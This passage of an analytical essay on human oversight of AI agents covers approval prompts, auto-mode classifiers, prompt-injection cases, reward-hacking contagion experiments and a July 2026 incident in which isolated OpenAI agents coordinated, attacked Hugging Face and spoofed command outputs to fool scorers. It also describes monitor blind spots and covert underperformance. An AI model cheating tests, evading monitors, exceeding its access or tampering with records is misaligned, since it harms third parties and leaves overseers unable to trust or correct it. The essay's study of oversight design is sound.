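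The supervisor could start with records that have unmet or unknown requirements, or assumptions that would change the answer. But some records with only green ticks also need checking, preferably against a source the agent did not use. An empty list of assumptions deserves suspicion too. Two participants in the third study worried that a short or empty list meant the display had left something out. If ten agents all assume that a family pays non-resident prices, a display could group those entries so that the supervisor decides only once.

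It may also be more useful for supervisors to record how thoroughly they checked an answer than how confident they feel. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 16 people each found one hidden defect and missed another. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher (out of 5) on the task where they found the defect. The ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings, so a manager could not use them to decide which of two reviewers was more careful.

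Finding a bad assumption is most useful if the supervisor can correct it easily. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies wanted to return to the step where the agent went wrong, change it and let the agent continue from there. That works for a calculation about aquarium tickets, but if the agent has already bought the tickets, the supervisor may have to ask for a refund.

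## Approval prompts in coding agents

With an approval prompt, the agent proposes a step, such as running a command, and the program around the agent holds it back until a person allows or refuses it. If the person refuses, the agent has to find another way or stop. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company's coding agent originally asked by default before every file change and terminal command.

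Many prompts also let a person approve more than the action shown. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, notes that the coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex distinguish approving one action from granting permission for a session or longer. One click on the broader option approves many later actions that the person hasn't seen.

### What the prompt shows

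An approval prompt usually shows the user the command but not what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

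An approval prompt shows one step at a time, and some steps do harm only because of earlier ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name are both fine, and nothing in the prompt shows that the file contains what the user wanted to keep private.

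They tested four prompts on 80 volunteers, 20 for each prompt. Every volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
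| The same facts, with related events linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising the facts better may also have helped. After adjustment, it was associated with 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, which includes no effect. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the two fuller prompts.

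Better prompts also take longer to read. The best one took 17 seconds longer than the plain one, or about 28 minutes over 100 prompts. The best prompt needs software that can work out the combined effect. In a separate test, the researchers' software detected 89.2% of 120 violations.

### How often people refuse

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (18 February 2026) covers people who started using Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

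Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97% in August. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are harmless and approving them is correct. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, but people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous command.

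An experiment Anthropic reported in August is more informative. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the agent for coding, and during each session replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may have occurred because testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects.

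People did much better in two smaller studies. With the plainest prompt, Hossain's volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked. Judging from the published figures, participants who were asked to approve each action separately blocked about 60% of those seven.

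The studies differ in many ways, but the share of bad requests probably matters a lot. Bad requests made up half of the total in one study and 39% in the other, while Anthropic's testers met only one among many harmless prompts. People learn to dismiss warnings that are nearly always false alarms. Real work is closer to Anthropic's experiment, so a test with many bad requests will probably make a prompt look safer than it is.

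### The automatic check

Anthropic has since replaced most of these prompts with auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions. It released a preview on 24 March 2026 and the general version on 10 July. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, except for users who had already chosen another setting. In October, the company announced that most of its other apps would follow.

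Anthropic describes three groups of actions. The agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder without one, because developers can review and undo those edits with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of the code. The second model checks everything else, including terminal commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

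The check has two stages. The model first quickly decides whether to allow an action, with instructions to block it if in doubt. If it blocks the action, it evaluates the action again with longer reasoning, which removes most of the false alarms. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval.

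| Test of the automatic check | Sample | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| Allowed real actions that went too far | 52 | 17% |
| Allowed artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Allowed the dangerous commands from the tester experiment | 1,053 | 11% |

The first three rows date from the preview and the last from August. The 17% is perhaps the most relevant figure because it comes from actions agents actually attempted, but it represents only nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user's request to "clean up" proposed changes doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

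Adding the testers' judgement to the automatic check would have made almost no difference. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%), and the testers refused six of the 116 it allowed, which would have raised the total to 89.6%. However, Yan's figures imply that the group with automatic review blocked about 54% of the excessive actions, slightly less than people who approved each action did. An automatic check may have its largest advantage in long sessions, where people stop reading.

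Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

The developer Simon Willison prefers auto mode to constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation that it is safe. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) notes that auto mode's check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison also doubts that it could stop an attack in which a project's instructions tell the agent to download a harmful package before running the tests. An outside company made 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's latest models with hidden instructions, and none succeeded in auto mode. Anthropic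 still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Other companies use similar checks. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that its check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and only about 7% of chats that use the check interrupt the user at all. People may read such rare prompts more carefully, or they may have lost track of the work by the time one appears.

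### Less attention, or a different way of supervising?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", extending Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to AI agents. In their account, people who approve prompt after prompt stop paying close attention. They also practise the underlying work less, so they gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge it. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to write confident, simplified plans that tired people accept.

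The position paper draws on other research, some of it about chatbots and older automation. It presents the training loop as a risk but does not measure it. Anthropic's tester experiment fits the paper's claim about attention, but it can't show whether people lose skill over months.

Anthropic interprets its usage data more favourably. It suggests that experienced users stop approving every step because they watch the agent instead and interrupt when something goes wrong. That would explain why automatic approval and interruptions rise together. New users can refuse a bad step at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt.

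An interruption doesn't necessarily mean that the user was watching for harm. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but these categories don't show how many. Experienced users may also give agents harder tasks, which need more input. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work, although their tasks in mid-2025 were short.

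*Let the Agent Do It?* adds that people may keep approving commands because they have a deadline. They may know that a command deserves a closer look and approve it anyway.

Better data could separate these explanations. The most useful study would follow the same people for several months and occasionally plant a fake dangerous action, in both manual and automatic mode. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors of this kind. The explanations predict different results:

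- If experienced users have switched to watching, they should catch planted actions in automatic mode at least as often as they did at the prompt when they were new, and early enough to stop them.
- If their attention is wearing down, they should catch fewer as a session goes on and recover after a break.
- If they are losing skill, a break should not help much, and they should also get worse at judging code without an agent.

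A company could also use its existing logs to check, for each harmful action, whether anyone interrupted it, how quickly, and whether the person had opened the affected file first. Counting interruptions alone leaves out the harmful actions that nobody stopped. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest checking whether people spend longer reviewing more complex work. They warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less reliable once people know they will be judged by it.

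### Control before the run starts

Supervisors can also prevent some mistakes before the agent begins. All 17 developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues saw a need to restrict their agents, but some put much more effort into it than others. Some kept a file of standing instructions, which one developer called "the most important asset", or a list of things the agent must never delete. Others kept the default settings, and one used an agent that another team had set up.

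The developers also planned the work with the agent. They split large tasks into pieces they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the hardest few lines of code themselves to show the agent which solution they wanted. This made later review easier. But many then assumed the agent had followed the agreed plan, although agents sometimes depart from their plans.

An agent may also ignore a plain-language instruction. Yan recounts a case where a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and didn't stop when told to. A rule enforced by the surrounding software would have worked whether or not the agent followed the instruction.

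One problem with enforced rules is that people avoid committing to them. One group in Yan's study set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when prompted. They saw fewer prompts than people who approved every action (10.9 versus 18), but the share of excessive actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, they had approved 133 when asked.

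Permissions also can't fully define a task. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the user had asked. An agent with permission to edit a project could rewrite half the code when asked to fix one bug.

### Which actions should wait for a person

Asking about an action is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is greater than the time it costs. The average benefit of one prompt is

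benefit = p × c × H

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, c is the chance that the person catches it, and H is the harm if nobody does. Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong and people catch 13.6% of the wrong ones, as in the tester experiment. If a mistake takes ten minutes to undo, each prompt saves an average of 0.08 seconds. If it destroys 200 hours of work, each prompt saves 98 seconds. Hossain's volunteers took about 16 seconds to decide on a plain prompt, so asking makes sense only in the second case.

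The calculation also understates the harm of unnecessary prompts. Each one makes people a little less likely to read the next, which lowers c for the prompts that matter.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing whose agents can read logs and edit files inside the user's project without asking. They need approval to change files elsewhere or to submit a computing job. The platform's designers added the rule about files outside the project partly because an agent could otherwise change the settings that control its own permissions.

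*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a more general approach to approval prompts that sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The software always blocks the most dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones, and asks a person about the rest.

This could remove nearly all prompts. Anthropic had a model classify almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent would ask for approval about eight times in every 1,000 actions. But the model classified each action separately, so it could have missed combinations like the invoice file. Whether an action is reversible can also depend on the situation. A command that discards changes to code may destroy a day's work unless the developer has saved them elsewhere, so Anthropic's automatic check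 looks for unsaved changes before allowing it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should tell the person whether they can recover from the action.

Batched review lets the agent finish a unit of work, then shows the person all the changes together. This makes it easier to see how steps relate, and it interrupts the person less often. But the software has to hold back irreversible actions, such as sending an email, until the review. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a version in the coding agent Devin, which asks for approval of the plan and later of the finished code.

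| Arrangement | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | Short tasks with few steps | People stop reading the prompts |
| Approve by reversibility and stakes | Long tasks with a few dangerous steps | The software may misjudge an action or miss a harmful combination |
| Review in batches | Work that the person can still reject or undo | An early mistake can spoil the whole batch |
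| Interrupt at will | Work that someone is already watching | Nobody may be looking when it matters |

These arrangements work best together. Batched approvals suit most coding, with a prompt before any irreversible step, and an interrupt button is easy to add. The button should not be the main protection for someone running several agents, because one agent can do a lot of damage while that person is reading about another.

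### Who bears the burden

A person who clicks "allow" has formally approved whatever follows, even if the prompt showed only a script's name. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that this makes users "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures that others helped cause. The report draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory.

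Passi and Singh list four things that effective oversight needs: knowledge of the system, a view of what it is doing, control over it, and timely intervention. They found that builders concentrate on intervention and sometimes control. One reason is that adding a prompt often takes less work than designing a record of the agent's actions that people can use.

They want builders to let users trace each part of a result back to the steps that produced it, and to give them practical ways to restrict an agent before it starts. Organisations that deploy agents should give reviewers time, training and authority, and decide in advance who can stop an agent, cancel its passwords or demand that it repeat the work. The tester experiment supports the point about organisations, because an employer who knows that reviewers may catch only one dangerous command in seven can't reasonably treat their approval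 as sufficient protection.

Samir Passi also co-wrote the developer interviews and the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than if separate teams had written them. On the other side, Anthropic sells the agent whose users it describes and benefits when that agent can run longer without stopping.

European law puts duties on both builders and deployers. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, intervene, and disregard, override or reverse the output. None of these requirements means that a person must approve every action, and Anthropic argues that regulators should not require it. Approving prompts without reading them would do little to meet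 the requirements.

Article 14 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring, so it would not normally cover a coding agent that edits a company's website. The requirements were due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed them. According to the law firm Steptoe, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

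## The July 2026 OpenAI incident and what agent displays fail to show

An approval prompt shows a person one agent's next step, so it can't show what hundreds of agents are doing together. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a case where this mattered. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated on a message board they had set up. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them access for six days and could redact their report, but did not pay them.

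The agents were taking ExploitGym, a security test in which each agent must break into a program through one specific weakness. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the model's full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

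Agents that were stuck worked together to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

### What staff noticed, and when

Agents had been leaving notes for one another since May on an internal service that supplied them with software. The table draws on the blog post and the technical report that OpenAI published with it.

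| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note asking others for a missing file | Nothing recorded |
| Late May | Some reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw this and some activity on the message board |
| 27 June | They used the board and probed the internal network | A security alert led staff to the board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
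| 4–5 July | Their heavy use brought down the software service | Staff opened a security incident and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the board |
| 8 July | They set up a new board, a day after OpenAI restarted the tests | Nothing recorded |
| 11–13 July | About 700 attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access, and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | They gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems | A security alert led staff to start stopping the test |
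| 20 July | | Staff connected their agents with the attack on Hugging Face |

OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible nine days after the attack began. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) listed among its main takeaways that the company had not known about the attack.

The alert on 27 June was a true alarm, and staff correctly traced it to agents using a message board, but they let the test continue. A more sensitive detector would not have changed that decision, but a rule that isolated agents must stop if they make contact might have. When the service failed a week later, the leaders handling the incident did not know about the board or did not grasp its significance. They treated the failure as a security fault, repaired it and approved a restart. Similarly, before the Three Mile Island accident, the people who needed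 the warning from Davis-Besse did not receive it or did not grasp its significance. If an alert about contact between agents had stayed open on a shared display until someone explained it, it would at least have been visible to the people approving the restart.

All three alerts came from tools that monitored the network, the service or the use of credentials. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. These monitors covered most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests.

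### Why each agent can look normal

On a dashboard with one card per agent, most of these agents would have appeared to be running. Trying unusual approaches for two days is reasonable in a hard security test. A one-line summary such as "looking for information about the target" could describe honest work or part of the attack.

Some agents risked their own tasks to gather information for the others, and a dashboard would show the result as an ordinary failed task. The coordinators would have been equally hard to pick out in a list that gave every agent a card of the same size. One agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and Wijk and colleagues found that nine of the 30 agents they sampled had received work that traced back to it.

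Counting across the whole fleet can reveal a change that no single agent's card shows. Suppose that in a normal hour, 20 of 1,000 agents use some resource that their task doesn't obviously require. An alarm for each case would sound 20 times an hour, nearly always for nothing, and the supervisor would soon ignore it. If the number rises to 60, each case still looks like the usual false alarm, but a fleet-wide count would show that such cases have tripled.

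If the agents are independent, the standard deviation of the hourly count is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 4.4, so chance would almost never produce 40 extra cases. If every pair of agents has a correlation of 0.01, as in the robotaxi example, the standard deviation is 14.7 and the same rise is only 2.7 standard deviations. A broken server could easily cause such a rise by making many agents look for a substitute. A high count is therefore a good reason to investigate but weak evidence of misconduct.

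### Four signals of a group at work

| Signal | What it looked like in July | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Contact between agents | 53 agents posted 1,188 messages in the main board's first three hours | The agents belong to one team |
| Shared files | Agents exchanged more than 5,000 files in under a week | They work on the same project |
| Sudden similarity | The share of agents on the board that had joined the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% in a day | Someone gave them all the same instruction |
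| Unexpected resources | Agents with a task about one program used outside accounts | The usual tool is broken |

Contact is the most useful of the four when agents are supposed to be isolated. The permitted amount is zero, so the supervisor doesn't have to choose a threshold. The signal was also there more than two days before the attack. When agents may cooperate, the display needs a list of which agents may contact which others. OpenAI allows some agents to delegate work to others, so an alarm for every message would be useless for those agents.

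Shared files are more helpful for finding out how far a problem has spread. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed much of the incident by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. A display that recorded who wrote and read each message could list every agent that had read a stolen password or a method for cheating.

Similar behavior across agents tends to be a late warning, since the damage has begun by the time most of them are attacking the same company. But similarity can also appear on a smaller scale, as on 9 July, when seven agents stopped within five minutes, more than in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. On a list of agents, the stops would have looked like seven separate crashes. After the stops, another agent warned the others to abandon a risky experiment that volunteers had been running on themselves, because the volunteers had all suddenly stopped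 posting. Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that the experiment caused the stops.

### Cheating that spreads

These agents shared a model and a goal as well as a message board, so we can't tell from the incident how much they influenced each other. Of the 533 that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined it. One justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it", but an agent with an impossible task might have cheated anyway.

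*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade code written just to satisfy a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it used such code to pass the faulty test.

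With the model used in most of the experiments, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams of 4 and 16, agents could read their teammates' earlier code, which the system marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

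Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without any marks. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

That gap probably overstates the effect of a cheating neighbour, because cheating neighbours were more common in later rounds, when other things had changed too. In a separate test, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%. The experiments in which Vaid changed only what agents could see are better evidence of copying. On a second problem in the same networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

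A dashboard based on test results would have made the cheating agents look like the best performers. Their code passed the visible tests, so their cards would have been green, while correct code failed and would have been marked red. As the cheating spread, more cards would have turned green each round, which a supervisor could have mistaken for progress. Sudden similarity among agents therefore deserves attention even when their results look good.

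Rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 agents (34%) cheated after seeing the cheat in the shared record, where nearly all cheats were marked as rejected. Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. When the code had no mark, 20% of agents cheated after a warning, but 82% did if the system had already accepted the cheat. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread. Switching to a new agent may also help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 39% for new agents that received only their notes and 32% for agents whose first record had been empty.

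### Monitors as the display's sensors

No supervisor can read the records of 1,200 agents, so software has to find the signals for the display. This software might be a program that counts messages in a server's log, a model that reads agents' reasoning, or a manager agent that assigns work to other agents and reports on it. These act as the display's sensors, and they can mislead a supervisor just as distant measurements misled operators of the simulated pasteurisation plant.

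Agents may alter the records a monitor reads. Wijk and colleagues found false command results in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people. But more careful tampering would be harder to find. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its scorers and monitors. The two accounts may be describing different records. It is safer for a display to take evidence of contact from a server that agents can't change, and to treat the agents' own records as a second source.

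A monitoring model can also misread a genuine record. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). Wijk and colleagues could not read them all in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. One overlooked a large amount of data in an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious and deceptive.

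The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which the investigators could only spot-check. A manager agent that reports to a busy supervisor could make the same mistakes, with less chance that anyone would catch them. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents it watches may share their blind spots, or even cooperate with them. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that their analysis agents had lied, but doubted that they would have noticed if the agents had.

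Even so, the investigation would not have been feasible in that time without them. In a more favourable example, OpenAI estimates that the reasoning monitors it had in August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident and adapting its monitoring to the behaviour it had found, so a new kind of failure might be harder to catch. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, so their investigation doesn't confirm the estimate.

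Two later findings are reasons for caution about reasoning monitors. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) explains that penalising a model's written reasoning can make the model mention its shortcuts less often, which doesn't show that it takes fewer of them. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that the company's monitors mostly missed a model's habit of quietly doing worse work on some safety research.

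An alert also has to lead to action. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This default might have stopped the test on 27 June. The burden on staff depends on the monitor's false-alarm rate. If 20,000 agents are running and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000 each day, staff receive 20 false alarms a day, which take ten hours to investigate at 30 minutes each. Grouping alerts that involve the same message board or file would reduce the work in a real incident, but would do little for unrelated false alarms.

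Supervisors could not have relied on the agents to report problems in July. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none did. Some of these agents thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. A reporting channel would be easy to provide, though agents that never looked for one might not use it.

### Should large swarms be banned?

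In *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026), Tom Davenport, who has co-written a book on AI agents, concludes from the incident that governments should outlaw large swarms of agents. He argues that agents need a human in the loop, and that this is possible only with a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten", because no person or team could keep track of what more agents were doing. He also discusses researchers at Google DeepMind who expect agents to monitor one another but concede that nobody yet knows how to make this work.

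The reply is that a person doesn't have to follow every agent, because monitors can watch the whole group and alert someone when it behaves oddly. OpenAI is working towards this, and eventually wants software to shut agents down in severe cases without waiting for a person.

Davenport's limit of ten agents is reasonable for someone who wants to understand each agent's work. In the queue example, one person could comfortably handle only four agents that often needed help. But Davenport cites no experiment for the number. It also does not hold for every kind of supervision, since one commander directed about a hundred robots by giving orders to groups.

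Vaid's results also suggest that size alone doesn't make agents misbehave. When the shared record was empty, none of 155 agents in teams of seven cheated, and only two of 159 in teams of 256 did. Yet cheating spread readily in teams of four, which a ban on groups of more than ten would not have covered.

Large numbers of agents are dangerous for two other reasons. The first is that at least one agent is more likely to find a way to contact the others. If each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% with ten agents and about 70% with 1,200, where the first to succeed can then reach 1,199 others. The second is that large groups can achieve more. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents together reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, though the researchers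 could not tell how much of the coordination helped.

Dividing the 1,200 agents into 120 groups of ten would not lower the 70%, but if the groups were really separate, the first agent to find a channel could reach only nine others. In July the groups would not have been separate. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that it believed were isolated, so a ban that counted only agents assigned to work together would not have applied. To cover this case, a law would have to count all the agents that can reach the same service, which would be much harder for a regulator to check and would also ban many harmless uses.

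Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. That makes monitoring more important, but it doesn't make it reliable. OpenAI's strongest evidence for monitors is a test on an incident it had already studied, and in June its staff had the right alert but let the agents continue.

The evidence supports limiting how many agents can reach one another more than it supports a fixed limit on how many one person runs. A company that wants larger connected groups should first show that its monitors and staff can stop such a group in time. It could plant harmless messages between supposedly isolated agents, without telling the staff on duty, and measure how long the staff take to pause the run. In July, the agents took a little over two days to get from the first message on their main board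 to Hugging Face's internal data. Once the method worked, hundreds of other agents joined within hours.

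## A display for 40 coding agents, worked out step by step

Much of the evidence in the OpenAI incident lay in relations between agents, which an ecological display is meant to show. The following example shows how such a display might help with an ordinary fleet, in which one engineer supervises 40 coding agents as they prepare a new version of an accounting program. The example and its numbers are invented, and nobody has built or tested the display.

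The release consists of 120 tasks. The agents have from 9 a.m. on Monday to 5 p.m. on Friday, or 40 working hours, and a budget of $4,000 for the AI models they run on. To keep the arithmetic simple, they work only while the engineer does. Each agent takes about one action a minute, such as editing a file or running a command, so the 40 agents together take about 2,400 actions an hour, or one every 1.5 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to supervise by reading each one.

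### Starting with the release, not the agents

Mitchell and colleagues object that current systems centre the agent and neglect what the overseer needs. Their objection applies to the obvious starting point here, a panel for each agent's plans and actions. Amelink (2010), in *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis*, describes making a similar mistake while designing a control station for small drones. The analysis mostly mapped the new automation and paid too little attention to the work the drones were for.

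The five-level hierarchy for the release therefore puts the agents near the bottom, beside the code they edit and the passwords they hold.

| Level | In the release | Where the display gets its data |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | A working release by Friday, within budget and without damage to the live service | Release tests, trial customers, the engineer's judgement |
| Abstract function | Money spent against work accepted; changes made against changes verified; access granted against access used | The model provider's bill, the test server, the login service |
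| Generalised function | Planning, editing, testing and deployment | The task plan and its dependencies |
| Physical function | Agents, repositories (stores of code and its history) and credentials (passwords and keys) | Version control and the login service |
| Physical form | Logs and files | The servers that hold them |

The top three levels would hardly change if people did the work instead of agents, which suggests that these levels describe the release rather than the automation. The data for the second level come from outside the agents, so an agent's mistaken summary can't distort the balances.

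### The balances on the overview screen

The balance between changes made and changes verified is the closest to a water tank. Each change to the code waits in a queue until the test server has checked it, so

changes waiting now = changes waiting before + changes made − changes checked

Suppose 66 changes are waiting at 1 p.m. on Wednesday. In the next hour the agents make 50 more and the server checks 35, so 81 should be waiting at 2 p.m. But the queue holds only 71, so ten changes have left it without a check.

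As with the leak in DURESS, no single number looks wrong. The overview can use the same funnel, with the changes made as the top bar, the changes checked as the bottom bar and the queue length beside them. These counts are exact, unlike flow readings, so the software can also do the subtraction and print "10 missing" under the funnel.

The display also has to account for all spending. The provider has billed $2,400 so far. The agents spent $1,150 of this on tasks that have since passed verification, $550 on tasks they report as complete and $460 on tasks still in progress. The remaining $240 can't be matched to any known task. A late record or unregistered helper agents could explain it. A plain budget gauge would show that 60% of the budget is spent, but not that some of the spending is unexplained.

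The third relation is a limit, which is that agents should use only the access they were granted and ideally should not hold much more than they use. In this fleet, 12 agents can change the live customer database, but only two have. The engineer could withdraw that permission from the other ten after checking why they have it. An agent that reverses failed deployments, for example, may go all week without needing the permission and then need it urgently.

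A summary in words could replace these graphics. *Relic* (2026), which describes a lasting organisation of agents, makes a "secretary" agent the person's main contact. It summarises the organisation's state and supplies the evidence on request. Schömbs, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Conversation to Orchestration*, likewise want a high-level control panel with details available when people need them. A secretary can answer questions that the designer of a fixed screen didn't foresee. But it also chooses what to leave out, and its summary would include the ten missing changes only if it had done the subtraction. It is safer to keep the balances permanently on the screen and let the engineer ask the secretary about them.

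### Reported, verified, stale and missing

By 2 p.m. on Wednesday, 21 of the 40 working hours have passed. The agents have reported 68 tasks complete, but only 46 of those count as verified. Another 40 tasks are in progress and 12 have not started.

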